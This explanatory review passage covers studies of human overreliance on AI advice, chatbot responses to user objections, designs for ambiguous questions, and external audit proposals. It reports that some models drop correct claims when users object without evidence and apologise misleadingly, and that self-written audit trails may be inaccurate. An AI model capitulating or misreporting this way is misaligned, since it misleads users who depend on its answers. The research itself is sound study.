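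Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school entrance exam and estimate how many beans were in two jars. They answered once, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. The logic advice was right about half the time. When it differed from their first answers, people given ordinary advice switched to it 66% of the time if it was right and 56% of the time if it was wrong.

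The other three groups saw modified advice. A one-sentence reminder to verify the information changed those figures to 71% and 44%, improving both. Highlighting uncertain words changed them to 52% and 38%, and giving hints instead of the answer changed them to 58% and 37%. Highlighting and hints reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but they may also have made people reject more of the right advice.

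The evidence that a standard reminder works best is thin, and it would be surprising if it did. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio between people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. They compared each remedy with ordinary advice on the logic questions and, using three definitions of reliance, on the bean jars. Only one of these 12 comparisons was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the bean jars.

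Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't measure the effect of doing so. It does show that people who have committed to an answer will still often give it up for a wrong one. Switching was more reasonable than that suggests, because participants had got only 36% of the logic questions right alone, and the researchers counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. A first answer may be most useful for deciding when to check, as in the example of the patient and the pharmacist, but these participants were asked not to consult anything else, so they could only choose between their own answer and the AI's.

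### When the user objects

A user who already has doubts can tell the chatbot that it is wrong and see what it does. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied this with 14 models and 210 questions that asked for facts, explanations or advice. After each model answered, the researchers sent it prepared objections of six kinds:

- the claim is false
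- it has no basis
- the model is incompetent or its reasoning is flawed
- the answer contradicts established knowledge
- the model isn't qualified to advise
- the advice could do harm

Each objection came in mild, medium and strong versions, and none offered new evidence. Another model then classified the 32,340 replies by what happened to the original claim (kept, softened, dropped or replaced), who was treated as the authority (the replying model, an outside expert or the user), the tone (accommodating, neutral or resistant) and the kind of support given.

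Models kept their claims in 65% of replies, softened them in 18%, dropped them in 15% and replaced them in under 2%. Their tone was accommodating in 85% of replies and resistant in about 2%. A third of replies included an apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim. A user who takes an apology to mean the chatbot has changed its answer will often be wrong.

When users objected, GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Grok 4.1 and the Qwen models kept their claims at least 25 percentage points more often than average, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B kept theirs at least 24 points less often. The kind of objection mattered too. When users called a factual claim false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it 23 points more often than usual, and the small DeepSeek model kept it 25 points less often than usual. More capable models were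 not consistently firmer. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the range of results matters more than any one model's result.

How the patient should respond depends on how much more often the chatbot backs down when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and, when he objects, backs down from 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it backs down, the chance that its first answer was wrong rises from 10% to about 47%. If it keeps its answer, the chance falls to about 2%.

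If the chatbot always backed down when the user objected, the chance that its answer was wrong would stay at 10%, because it would have backed down from a right answer too. The chance would also stay at 10% if the chatbot never backed down, so the user would learn nothing by objecting in either case. Always backing down is more harmful, though, because it may lead the user to abandon an answer that is usually right.

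The data from Alnasser and colleagues can't provide the percentages for this calculation. About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct. That left too few wrong answers to show whether models back down more readily when they should. A good model would have kept nearly all its claims on those questions. Advice is harder to judge, since a model may be right to soften it. In health advice, 57% of replies deferred to someone else, often by suggesting a doctor.

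The patient could learn more by objecting twice, first saying only that he has doubts and then mentioning the leaflet that warns against the remedy. If the chatbot changes its answer only after he mentions the leaflet, the change is more likely due to the leaflet than to his objecting.

### Designs that keep a question open

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose changes at several stages to stop models from choosing one meaning of an ambiguous term without anyone noticing. During training, developers could reward a model for recognising that a question has several readings, and for listing them or asking which one the user means. Test sets for this ability include AmbigQA and CLAMBER. Developers could also reward hedging or declining to answer when that is better than a decisive reply.

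Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system for organisations that use models to apply rules. It judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and, if the verdicts differ, sends the case to the people who wrote the policy. In Mason City, this could have separated the books that ChatGPT flagged under every wording from those it flagged under only some. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a model could compare a new case with cases people have already decided.

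A chat system could show several interpretations side by side and let users switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". When a request leaves out details, the system could list the choices it would otherwise make without telling the user. A manager asking for the most qualified candidate might then see separate settings for output and teamwork.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't test these proposals. They point to a tutoring chatbot that gives hints instead of full solutions, which Bastani and colleagues tried with high school mathematics students, but that research was about learning, not ambiguity. Poelitz and colleagues' descriptions offer some indirect support for stating an interpretation openly, since the descriptions helped people catch misunderstandings without making them reject correct moves.

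### Checks that don't depend on the user

Other people could do some of the doubting for users. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside checks on AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, want experts to test such systems in each field before release, against agreed thresholds for competence. They also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields like medicine and law.

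They also want a system to provide an audit trail on request, showing its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion. Secure digital credentials would identify the developer and the model version. Systems that exchange information would log their questions and answers so that another system or a person could investigate a disagreement. Developers would publicly record major updates and retract false outputs.

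Parts of this proposal would help with problems the patient can't solve alone. Expert testing could show him how often a chatbot is right about heart problems, and a version number would show whether the result applied to the version he was using. But the proposal is a framework, and the paper reports no trial of it. Parts of it resemble existing practice, such as benchmarks and tools that record where digital content came from, but as a whole it would work only if most developers joined. Records of who produced something can threaten privacy, and they don't show whether it is true. An audit trail that the model writes itself could also be inaccurate.

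### The price of more doubt

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to an explanation made people spend about 13 seconds longer on a question when the AI was right and 23 seconds longer when it was wrong. If those differences held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, a user would spend about 24 more minutes on 100 questions and get roughly two more right. Checking is worth that time for questions about heart pills, but not for trivial ones such as the colour of a turtle.

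People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that best reduced overreliance in earlier work were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Bo and colleagues found that participants considered the AI less helpful when any of the three changes was made to its advice, even the one-sentence reminder. They also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. A developer that added extra steps to its chatbot could lose users to a chatbot without them, unless it kept those steps for questions where a mistake would be serious.

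Showing alternatives also risks false balance when a question is settled. Marchal and colleagues think a system should recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes it. They also acknowledge that users may find unrequested minority views irrelevant or pedantic. If a chatbot always listed three positions, the patient would see three on whether to have the catheter procedure, where reasonable people differ, and three on whether antibiotics cure a cold, which they do not.
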